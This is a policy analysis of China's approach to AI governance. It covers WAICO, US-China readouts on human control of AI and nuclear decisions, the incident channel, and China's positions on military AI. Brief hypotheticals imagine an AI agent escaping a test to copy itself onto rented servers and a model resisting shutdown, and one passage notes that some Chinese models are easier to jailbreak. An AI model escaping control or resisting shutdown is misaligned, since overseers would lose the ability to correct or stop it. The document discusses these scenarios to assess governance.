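The Chinese government describes WAICO mainly as a service to developing countries. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi calls it a response to the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development". The report also quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Hárs noticed that Guterres stopped short of endorsing the organisation, and the phrase describes only its origin.

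Guo was more specific in November, saying China would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South so that every country could share in the benefits of AI. He did not mention risk, and this omission fits Blablová's reading better than Magliveras's. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), gave more weight to governance, warning that technology was advancing rapidly while governance remained fragmented. It said cooperation on governance could not wait (等不得), but the action it praised was the ratification itself.

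Blablová sees one way WAICO could make AI safer, which is to encourage stricter testing. Studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. Stricter testing would therefore benefit the many countries that use these models. WAICO's existing functions would allow it to train officials from countries such as Togo or Laos to test a model before their government bought it. China would have to accept that some of its customers might then publish unflattering results.

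## The understandings with the United States on human control of AI

The United States has stayed out of WAICO, so China has to deal with it directly on AI. The two countries have never signed a treaty on AI, but they have held a handful of meetings, after which each government publishes its own summary, called a readout. If a commitment appears in both readouts, either government can later cite it to the other. If it appears in only one, the other government may have understood the conversation differently or preferred not to commit itself in public.

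### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Shortly before the summit, the South China Morning Post had reported that the two leaders were ready to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads, but on AI they announced only the talks.

Officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese delegation in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs led the delegation, which included officials from the science ministry, the NDRC and the CAC. Both governments said they had exchanged views on the risks of AI and how each country manages them.

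The two accounts otherwise had little in common. Only the White House mentioned American concern about the misuse of AI, including by China. Only the Chinese account included a protest against American "restrictions and suppression" (限制打压) of China's AI industry, along with China's usual request that the UN be the main channel for governing AI. The two governments announced no joint commitment and held no second round before Biden left office.

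### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met again on 16 November 2024 during a summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, in Peru. This time both governments' readouts included a commitment to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China therefore accepted a restraint that the United States had asked for, which makes the Lima sentence the clearest agreement on AI between the two countries.

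It required China to give up very little, however. The party insists on its own command of the armed forces, and Xi chairs the commission that controls them. He has no obvious reason to let a machine decide on nuclear war. The two governments did not agree on a way to check compliance, and it is hard to see how an outsider could inspect a nuclear command system for AI software.

The wording covers only the final decision. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. An AI system could give a president a similar false warning and recommend firing back within minutes. If the president agreed, a human would still have made the decision, as the statement requires.

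### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), the two governments agreed during the visit to hold a new round of talks on AI safety.

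AI safety was not the main business of the visit. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the results as a source of stability and confidence for businesses. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists discussed the new channels for consultation, and the editors called the channels' promise "uncertain".

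Former American officials told Chow that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a good reason for Americans to attend. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States, so each side has a reason to listen carefully and reveal little.

The next talks took place the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September, as part of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as candid, in-depth and constructive. The American negotiator, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

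### Washington, September 2026

After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced the same two results in nearly identical sentences. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

| | Chinese version | American version |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of AI | Risks and benefits of SI |
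| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |

According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House announced that both leaders would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China did not report this agreement, and its state news agency, Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence" throughout *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

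According to the Chinese readout of the talks on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and together prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. He added that AI "must be kept under human control", in the English version quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese text carried by Sputnik uses 管控 for "control", a word officials also use for managing risks or disagreements. At WAIC in July, Xi had used the plainer 控制. A government could claim to exercise 管控 over AI by regulating it, whether or not anyone could stop a particular model.

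Xi repeated the point in public at the White House, where he said that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep the development of AI always under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The newspaper took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries.

Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also". The Chinese readout does not support his claim about China's position. But Xi did not propose a specific boundary either, at least in the published accounts, so the practical difference between the two positions was smaller than their language suggested.

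### What the incident channel could do

Neither government has defined an "incident", and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. Some commentators' comparison of the new channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow is therefore generous. The Americans and the Soviets followed their hotline with a 1971 agreement that at least roughly defined when they had a duty to notify each other: immediately after any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

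Suppose an AI agent belonging to a company in Hangzhou escapes from a test and starts copying itself onto rented servers in Virginia. American officials might mistake it for a Chinese state cyberattack. A call from Beijing could prevent retaliation and help both sides find the copies. But the company would first have to tell the Chinese government, which would then have to admit the failure to its main rival.

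China's past use of such channels gives some reason for doubt. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up their unfinished work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

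Even a channel that worked perfectly would not be a binding limit, because a government could report an incident and let the laboratory continue its work. But the channel could make a limit easier to agree on later. Officials who had exchanged reports of real accidents for a few years would have some idea of which capabilities cause trouble and whether the other side tells the truth.

### China's answer about its own policy

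The channel seems to be more an American idea than a Chinese one. At the Foreign Ministry's press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist pointed out that China had always favoured broad, multilateral arrangements, while the United States preferred a narrow focus on safety and alerts, and asked whether China was changing its position.

The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel for global governance, according to Sputnik. Xinhua reported in Japanese that he also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States, and that he called such talks an important way to develop AI for everyone's benefit and part of building a stable relationship between the two countries.

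On this account, the bilateral talks supplement the UN rather than replace it. The policy is coherent, since two governments can set up a telephone line much faster than 193 can negotiate a treaty. It also helps China keep its standing with developing countries, which might resent a private arrangement between the two AI powers.

American officials were firmer about the limits of dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Each government has thus told its own supporters that the talks will not change its approach.

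### The trap in "super intelligence"

Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at practically all intellectual work. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI, including existing chatbots and image generators. An "SI incident" could therefore involve a system much less intelligent than a person, and a dialogue on SI need not cover superhuman systems.

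The White House's sentence commits the two governments only to talk about AI, but a reader who missed this could mistake the September announcement for a historic agreement. In October 2025, thousands of scientists and public figures had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. An agreement between the two governments to discuss the risks of superintelligence in that sense would have acknowledged the central fear of AI safety researchers.

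Chinese readers can make the opposite mistake, because 超级智能 ("superintelligence") usually has the researchers' meaning in Chinese. Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting in November reports that Trump proposed closer cooperation in farm products, energy and 超级智能. A Chinese reader who does not know how Trump uses the word might conclude that he wants to build superhuman AI with China. Xi's sentence in the same readout uses 人工智能, the ordinary term for AI. The drafters seem to have kept each leader's own word, which would be unexpected if both had adopted the American term.

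The broad American usage also affects the promise about military decisions that Bessent reported after Shenzhen. If SI means all AI, the promise would cover a simple program that picks targets from drone footage as well as a future superhuman AI strategist. That would make the promise more useful, because such simple programs already exist.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year alongside the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Nine days before the meeting, Bessent had told an audience in New York that he expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Testing before release would have been a more specific subject than anything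 in the September announcement, and Chinese law offers little on such testing for the most serious dangers.

Xinhua's Chinese readout contains nothing about testing, the dialogue or the incident channel. Its only sentence on AI comes near the end of Xi's remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs and telephone fraud. In that sentence, Xi calls for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI *anquan* risks, and ensure that AI is always under human control (始终处于人类控制之下).

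The wording is a little firmer than in September, when Xi told Trump that the two sides "can" (可以) continue their dialogue. In Shenzhen he said that they "should" (应当) coordinate, and he went back from 管控 to 控制. But the readout attributes this sentence to Xi, and its paragraph on Trump's remarks has no matching commitment. Its paragraph on joint results mentions only an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

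The best-known American claims about the meeting come from two television interviews. In the first, with NBC on the day of the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed SI and shared a strong interest in it. He said, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," and added that they "didn't get into the definition" of what that meant. These quotations come from *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), published by the news aggregator BigGo Finance. The article converts every sum into yen, so it may be a translation from Japanese, and the quotations may not be Trump's exact words.

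BigGo reported in its headline that the two sides had agreed to establish guardrails, but Trump, as quoted, described only a shared opinion that some guardrails would be good.

Bessent made the second claim on CNBC on 20 November, after returning from China. He gave three versions of it in the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carried a Reuters report:

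- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a single drone choosing a single target. Under the other two, an army could let that drone attack by itself as long as a person had ordered the operation. Commanders already order nearly all major operations, so the third version would change almost nothing. "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute is involved in the decision but can hardly have judged each one.

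Bessent called the understanding one of the trip's main achievements. But eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work.

China's published account of the meeting confirms neither claim. It does not contain the phrase "minimum guardrails" or an equivalent, and it does not mention military AI. Reuters' report of Bessent's interview includes no Chinese response, and China does not seem to have denied either claim.

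China may have had innocent reasons for its silence. Chinese officials used to object to American talk of "guardrails" between the two countries, and in 2023 the foreign minister, Qin Gang, complained that the term really meant China should not respond when attacked. Xi's staff may have avoided the word for that reason, although China used it for language models in its chair's statement at WAIC. They may also have thought that the sentence on human control already covered the military point. But China published the nuclear commitment after Lima, and it could have published this promise after Shenzhen. Until it does, the promise Bessent described remains an American account of what Xi accepted in private.

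The wider APEC meeting produced even fewer specifics. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials this year, told reporters on 17 November that members had reached an important consensus on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). He mentioned the safe deployment and responsible application of AI and the role of data in its growth. APEC's 21 economies can agree on these subjects without changing what they do, and their APEC commitments are voluntary. The day before, the United States had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in foreign data centres.

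### Trump's refusal, and how to test China's offers

Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same day he praised minimum guardrails. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. BigGo Finance quotes him as saying he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" and would not allow them. He had told the UN General Assembly much the same in September.

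This makes China's offers hard to test. Xi can call for human control, confident that Trump will not respond by proposing a treaty and inspections of Chinese laboratories. China gets credit for wanting safeguards without having to accept any. But a government that sincerely wanted a binding limit might well behave the same way, since it would see little point in drafting one for a president who had already refused.

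China has sometimes made arms control proposals without a willing partner, though. In July 2024 it circulated a paper to members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty proposing that the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another, although it knew the United States had long rejected the idea. A similar paper on AI could name a capability at which both countries would stop training and describe how each would check the other. Even if Trump refused, the proposal would embarrass him and be good evidence of China's intentions. The published accounts of the 2026 summits mention no such proposal.

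The incident channel offers a more modest test, because Trump has already agreed to it. If a Chinese model escapes its developer's control, Beijing will have to choose between calling Washington and staying quiet. A prompt call about an embarrassing failure would be stronger evidence than another speech on human control. Negotiators could also learn from how China wants to define an incident. A definition limited to attacks by criminals and terrorists would cover dangers that both governments blame on outsiders. Including the behaviour of companies' own models would open Chinese laboratories to scrutiny as well as American ones.

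Competition between the two countries affects even this small test. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Chinese officials may fear that a report of an accident would become an argument for stricter chip controls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

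### China's record on military AI elsewhere

China had taken positions on military AI for years before Bessent's announcement, mostly in UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Governments have also held three summits outside the UN on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM).

| Date | Occasion | What China did |
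|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | UN talks on autonomous weapons, Geneva | Supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them |
| December 2021 | Review conference of the same convention | Submitted a paper asking that weapons stay under human control and that people be able to suspend them |
| February 2023 | First REAIM summit, The Hague | Endorsed the call to action, as did the United States |
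| December 2023 | General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained; 152 states voted for it and 4 against |
| September 2024 | Second REAIM summit, Seoul | Attended, but did not endorse the "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 states supported |
| December 2024 | General Assembly resolution on military AI | Voted in favour |
| February 2026 | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña in Spain | Did not endorse the declaration; neither did the United States |

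The 2018 offer is the nearest China has come to proposing a binding limit on AI, but its value depends on China's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is extremely narrow. In a paper for the same talks, China listed five features: the weapon must be lethal, operate without human control for its whole task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by itself in ways that go beyond human expectations.

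A drone that hunts for soldiers on its own but has an off switch would fall outside this definition. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate ones. China could accept such a ban and keep every autonomous weapon its forces are likely to find useful. Its position on development would have a similar effect, because a state that may develop and stockpile a forbidden weapon can start using it as soon as it decides to break the treaty.

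In 2022 China refined the idea by dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have features like those five, and acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. The human control requirement could be a major restriction if it meant that a person must approve each attack, but if it meant only that a commander can recall the weapon, it would permit most of what armies plan to build. The State Council's white paper of June 2026 demands that weapons stay under human control "at all times" but does not make clear which meaning applies. American policy is no stricter, since the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but not a person's approval for every strike.

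China's abstention in December 2023 was cautious even by these standards, because the resolution mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. China prefers to keep the subject in the Geneva talks because they work by consensus, which lets China, Russia or the United States block a result. The vote a year later on military AI in general was easier because that resolution encouraged discussion and did not single out any type of weapon.

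The states that endorsed the blueprint at the Seoul summit wanted humans to control and take part in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. That would cover the early-warning system in the Petrov example, at least in principle. China declined to endorse the blueprint, and two months later in Lima agreed with Biden on a sentence that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

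China may have objected to the wider commitment because its forces want AI in early warning and intelligence analysis. It may also have preferred a statement negotiated as an equal with the United States to a document drafted by American allies. The published record is not enough to tell these motives apart. WAICO's founding agreement restricts it to civilian AI, so any further Chinese commitments on military AI will have to come from discussions in Geneva, the General Assembly or the talks with Washington.

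## Openness to binding limits or diplomacy: the cases compared

China has negotiated a treaty on AI, regulated chatbots and promised an American president that people, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but none of these is a binding limit on frontier AI. The table compares the seven cases on the four questions from the first section.

| Case | Issuer and force | Frontier dangers named | Point at which work must stop | Outside check or penalty |
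|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' remarks, 2018–2026 | Xi and the Politburo; no legal force, great political weight | Loss of control, since January 2026 | None | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | TC260; guidance | Weapons knowledge, cyberattacks, escape from human control, self-improvement | "Circuit breakers" for undefined extreme situations | Officials describe third-party and spot checks; no penalties |
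| Domestic law | Legislature, CAC and ministries; binding | Very few; the filing tests mostly concern content | None for training; conditions on public release and export | The CAC can fine companies and suspend services; foreigners have no role |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Foreign Ministry; a proposal | Misuse by terrorists; AI outside human control | None, unless "always under human control" counts | None |
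| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Published at WAIC and sent to the UN; a proposal | Unspecified "risks and threats" | None | None; suggests mutual recognition of tests |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Treaty, one ratification short of entering into force | Unspecified "risks, challenges and impacts" | None | No known provision for inspections or penalties |
| Understandings with the United States, 2024–2026 | Matching readouts; political promises | AI in nuclear decisions; undefined "incidents" | AI may not decide to use nuclear weapons | None; a channel for reporting incidents |

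Chinese officials describe the dangers in most detail to Chinese readers. TC260 wrote about self-copying models and weapons knowledge mainly for engineers and regulators, while the proposals to other governments became vaguer about such subjects between 2023 and 2026. Zhang Jun's "stop button", the Bletchley Declaration and Xi's keynote are exceptions. Still, if the government raised catastrophic risks only to impress foreigners, it would probably have given more detail abroad than at home.

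Chinese texts tend to have less legal force when they address more serious dangers. Companies face penalties over forbidden content, personal data and missing labels, but not for ignoring TC260's advice on weapons knowledge. This may be partly because the guidance is recent, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. But two years after the first framework, work on the most serious risks has gone no further than voluntary benchmarks and a working group.

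The only acts China has said AI must never perform are military. In the Lima statement, it ruled out letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, and in 2018 it supported a ban on using a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. Both are limits on use. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI had become an "irreversible trend", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

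Chinese officials also appeal to fears of AI when they criticise the US military. After reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to companies' AI models, China's defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned that the world of *The Terminator* could come true, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

### Would China's leaders accept mutual limits?

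One reading is that China's leaders fear losing control of AI and would accept limits if others did too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, collected evidence for this reading in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* makes the milder claim that Chinese leaders are open to the idea that sharing what they have learned may serve China.

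The full argument needs three premises:

1. The leaders believe that advanced AI could escape human control.
2. They would rather see every country restrained than none.
3. They would accept restraint in a binding form, with outside checks.

MIRI itself claims only that China is willing to engage and coordinate, so the third premise goes beyond its memo.

The first premise is probably true, though nobody outside the leadership can say how strong its fear is. Xi warned the Politburo about loss of control in January 2026, and TC260 has made its warnings more urgent with each version. This official evidence is stronger than a sceptic would allow, but the memo's references to extinction and "existential" risk all appear in the five entries on CnAISDA and individual scholars. The other seven entries quote leaders, diplomats, ministries or the Bletchley Declaration.

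The second premise has some support from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. According to MIRI, he warned at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries would lead to a grey rhino, meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. Sheehan and Singer, however, judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". But China might do so even if it preferred mutual restraint, because it may not trust other countries to hold back too. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that China's current behaviour is weak evidence for or against the premise.

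The third premise is the weakest. *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Yao Xu, 2026), which Xinhua published in August 2026, praised the WAIC chair's statement for its guardrails and tiered management, but added that governance cannot bind innovation with "fixed, unchanging rules". Yao is a scholar at Fudan University, so this is not official policy, but the objection applies directly to a capability threshold with a penalty attached.

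Distrust of the United States is another obstacle. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in the May 2026 magazine article *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have made officials wary of deals that could lock China into second place. According to an article in China-US Focus, Chinese diplomats tend to see trust as a condition for cooperation, whereas Western diplomats expect rules and transparency to build it.

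China has nevertheless accepted inspections of another dangerous technology. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since hosted hundreds of visits by international inspectors. Its acceptance is consistent with Zhao's explanation, because the treaty applies the same ban to every member and did not leave China behind a stronger rival. A limit on AI that froze an American lead would be harder for China to accept. The China-US Focus article suggests there is some room for change, because an AI system that escapes control in one country can harm others whether or not they trust each other.

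Chinese proposals also include narrow agreements. According to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute that sharply criticises American AI policy still listed joint governance of models that could help make biological weapons as a feasible area of cooperation. The institute did not speak for the government.

### Safety language as diplomacy

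The less flattering reading is that Chinese officials talk about safety mainly to win over developing countries, weaken American export controls and gain influence over standards. Wong and Fedasiuk's argument about technological leadership is a version of this reading. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues more bluntly that China knows it is behind in foundation models and hardware, so it gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up.

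The premise about developing countries is well supported. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer described WAICO as a way to move the Global South onto Chinese technology, and thought its offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations. But developing countries mostly want access to AI, and some distrust talk of safety. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan, a WAICO signatory, warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

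Warnings about loss of control are therefore a poor way to recruit these governments, and China left them out of the 2025 action plan and WAICO's stated purposes. The warnings make more sense as an appeal to rich countries and experts, which would fit Xiaomeng Lu's view that China must engage with shared fears to be a credible leader.

The connection between export controls and diplomacy is explicit. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington. A commerce ministry statement in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* offered professional talks on AI and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese AI companies.

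Warning that AI systems may escape human control gives American officials more reason to keep chips from China, so a Chinese government that cared only about getting chips would do better to call AI an ordinary technology, like electricity. China responds that export controls themselves make AI less safe. According to Yicai, ambassador Fu Cong told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that exclusive "small circles" (小圈子) would split technical standards and so create serious hidden dangers for global security. Split standards could make safety tests harder to compare, but countries could still agree on a limit.

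The third premise concerns standards and institutions. Michael Caster, in the CEIAS collection, noted that China prefers intergovernmental UN processes to ones that also include companies and campaigners, such as the Internet Governance Forum. Most governments want influence over rules, so wanting it reveals little about a government's motives. The content of the rules is better evidence. China has mostly sought sovereignty, equal access and compatible technology, and has not used its influence to propose a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

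Even if all three premises are true, the safety language could still be sincere. The Soviet Union gained a propaganda advantage in the 1950s by calling for an end to nuclear tests, and in 1963 it signed a treaty banning most of them. Foreign governments could similarly ask China to act on a statement it made for diplomatic reasons.

### Whose control?

Other analysts doubt that China and its foreign partners mean the same thing by "control". They think the word in Chinese policy means above all the party's control, so a joint promise of "human control" hides a disagreement. China Media Project makes a similar argument about *anquan*, and the Jamestown Foundation makes one about sovereignty. Rebecca Arcesati raises the broader point about human control as a possibility. Sheehan and Singer write that the party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control".

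The premise about language is partly true. 可控 (controllable) is ambiguous, but 失控 (loss of control) and 人类控制 (human control), which Xi used in his keynote, are clearer. Even these terms don't specify which humans should control what. According to Pekingnology, the People's Daily interviewed Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, at the end of July under a headline about AI's challenge to 人主体性, people's standing as subjects who think and act for themselves. This is close to the wider idea Arcesati described.

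The second premise is that Chinese enforcement reveals Chinese priorities, and the state enforces content controls most. A fair objection is that regulators everywhere begin with existing harms, and Chinese models have only recently come near the frontier. That objection is becoming less persuasive. In October 2026 officials wrote numerical thresholds for the largest models into draft export rules, but the test a company must pass before launching a chatbot in China still has no section on weapons or models escaping human control.

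The last step in the argument is that the disagreement would matter in practice. Sheehan and Singer's phrase suggests a reason to doubt this. The party cannot control an AI system that nobody can control, so its interest in its own power gives it a reason to prevent the worst accidents.

The two meanings of control would lead to different conclusions in less extreme cases. Suppose China and the United States signed a rule that AI must remain under human control, and a model in a Hangzhou laboratory then resisted shutdown during a test. American officials might call this a breach. Chinese officials could reply that the model was under control because the state supervised the laboratory. Foreign inspectors could settle the question, but the party would have to give up some control over a strategic industry to admit them. If this reading is right, China would far more readily accept strict limits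 that it polices itself than looser limits policed by others.

### What each reading explains

| Reading | Explains well | Explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders fear loss of control and would accept mutual limits | The January speech to the Politburo; TC260's growing detail; consent to an incident channel | No proposed threshold; nearly automatic licences for publishing controlled models; WAICO's lack of work on frontier risks |
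| Safety language serves diplomacy | Aid as the centre of WAICO; complaints about chips beside warnings about AI; the higher place of risk in Xi's keynote | Detailed warnings for Chinese engineers; the absence of loss of control from the Foreign Ministry's readout of the keynote |
| "Control" means the party's control | Strict content rules; the broad use of 可控; the preference for state-led institutions | The exemption for models that companies keep to themselves; support for open weights, which nobody can recall |

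The exemption for internal models is a problem for two of the readings. A leadership that feared losing control of AI, or one that wanted to control everything, should want to know what its laboratories are running. Officials may have thought in 2023 that models were too weak to be dangerous before release, but that explanation is harder to accept now that TC260 has warned of AI improving itself.

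The readings are compatible except in their strongest versions. Leaders can fear an accident, use that fear to gain influence and assume that the party should control the technology. Different readings may also fit different offices. Concern about the technology best explains TC260's work, diplomacy best explains the proposals of the Foreign Ministry and NDRC, and the party's wish to control information best explains the CAC's chatbot rules. The domestic documents are good evidence against the strongest claims, such as that safety language is *nothing but* diplomacy. The evidence that China would accept a binding limit is much weaker, because it consists mostly of general statements and behaviour in other fields.

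### Official silence on red lines and a ban

Two public appeals in autumn 2025 gave China an opportunity to be more specific. The Call for AI Red Lines, published on 22 September, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Its signatories included ten Nobel laureates. The statement seeking a ban on developing superintelligence followed a month later.

No Chinese official is known to have endorsed, rejected or directly answered either appeal. The state broadcaster CGTN covered the first as a news story in *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). Two days after the Call appeared, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a Security Council meeting on AI that countries must keep to the "bottom line" of peaceful use and "security and controllability", according to the Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the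 Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), which does not mention the Call. The following day he told another UN meeting that AI governance should protect every country's right to develop AI.

The American response was easier to interpret. At the Security Council meeting, White House adviser Michael Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. China's silence spared it any negative consequences and left it more room to support red lines later.

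The superintelligence statement came out on 22 October 2025, and no journalist asked about it at the Foreign Ministry's press conferences on the following two days. Governments often ignore open letters, so the ministry's silence is only weak evidence of opposition. The ministry does comment on private appeals when it sees a Chinese interest at stake, as it did in September 2026 when Dario Amodei's essay called for tighter chip controls.

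Later official uses of "red line" (红线) do not answer the Call either. The State Council's white paper of June 2026 mentions a "red line of security and ethics" without specifying where it lies. In China the expression often refers to ordinary regulation. For example, the Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* says that the 2023 rules on generative AI already place red lines around unsafe training practices. Chinese officials can also set precise red lines when they want to. The farmland red line is 1.8 billion *mu* (120 million hectares), and local officials can be punished for losing protected land.

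Chinese scientists have gone much further than officials, though their signatures commit no one else. According to MIRI, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both the 2023 letter asking for a pause in training giant models and that year's statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026, Tsinghua University scientists and foreign colleagues signed a declaration asking states to recognise the common threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

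Party media have given some of these scientists space. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpted a People's Daily commentator's interview with Zeng about the proposed ban. In the text reprinted by the Macau Post Daily, he said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence, and that slowing down a little was better than risking an irreversible disaster. He also praised Xi's 2023 initiative. The editors noted that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

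According to Logogram, prominent Chinese experts sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote, but they have considerable freedom when the leadership has not settled on an opinion. Zeng's interview therefore suggests that slowing superintelligence is a permitted subject in China, but it is not evidence that the government supports the idea.

A year later, at the Security Council on 23 September 2026, Amodei made a more concrete proposal. Roytburg reported that he suggested starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. According to Yicai's summary, Fu Cong used the same meeting to call for cross-border cooperation against inherent and secondary risks, action against terrorists who misuse AI, and final human decisions in military matters. The summary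 includes no response on verification.

### Would limits elsewhere leave China free to go ahead?

Opponents of limits on advanced AI often say that limits would hand the lead to China. The claim covers two situations. In one, the United States and its allies stop alone. In the other, China never joins an agreement, or signs one and then breaks it.

If Americans stopped alone, no existing Chinese law would require Chinese laboratories to stop too, and they would have reasons to continue. Alibaba has publicly embraced the goal of superintelligence, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). Moonshot claimed world-class results for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society disputes the idea of a race in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. But even if China's leaders do not think they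 are racing, a company such as Alibaba could overtake a competitor that had stopped.

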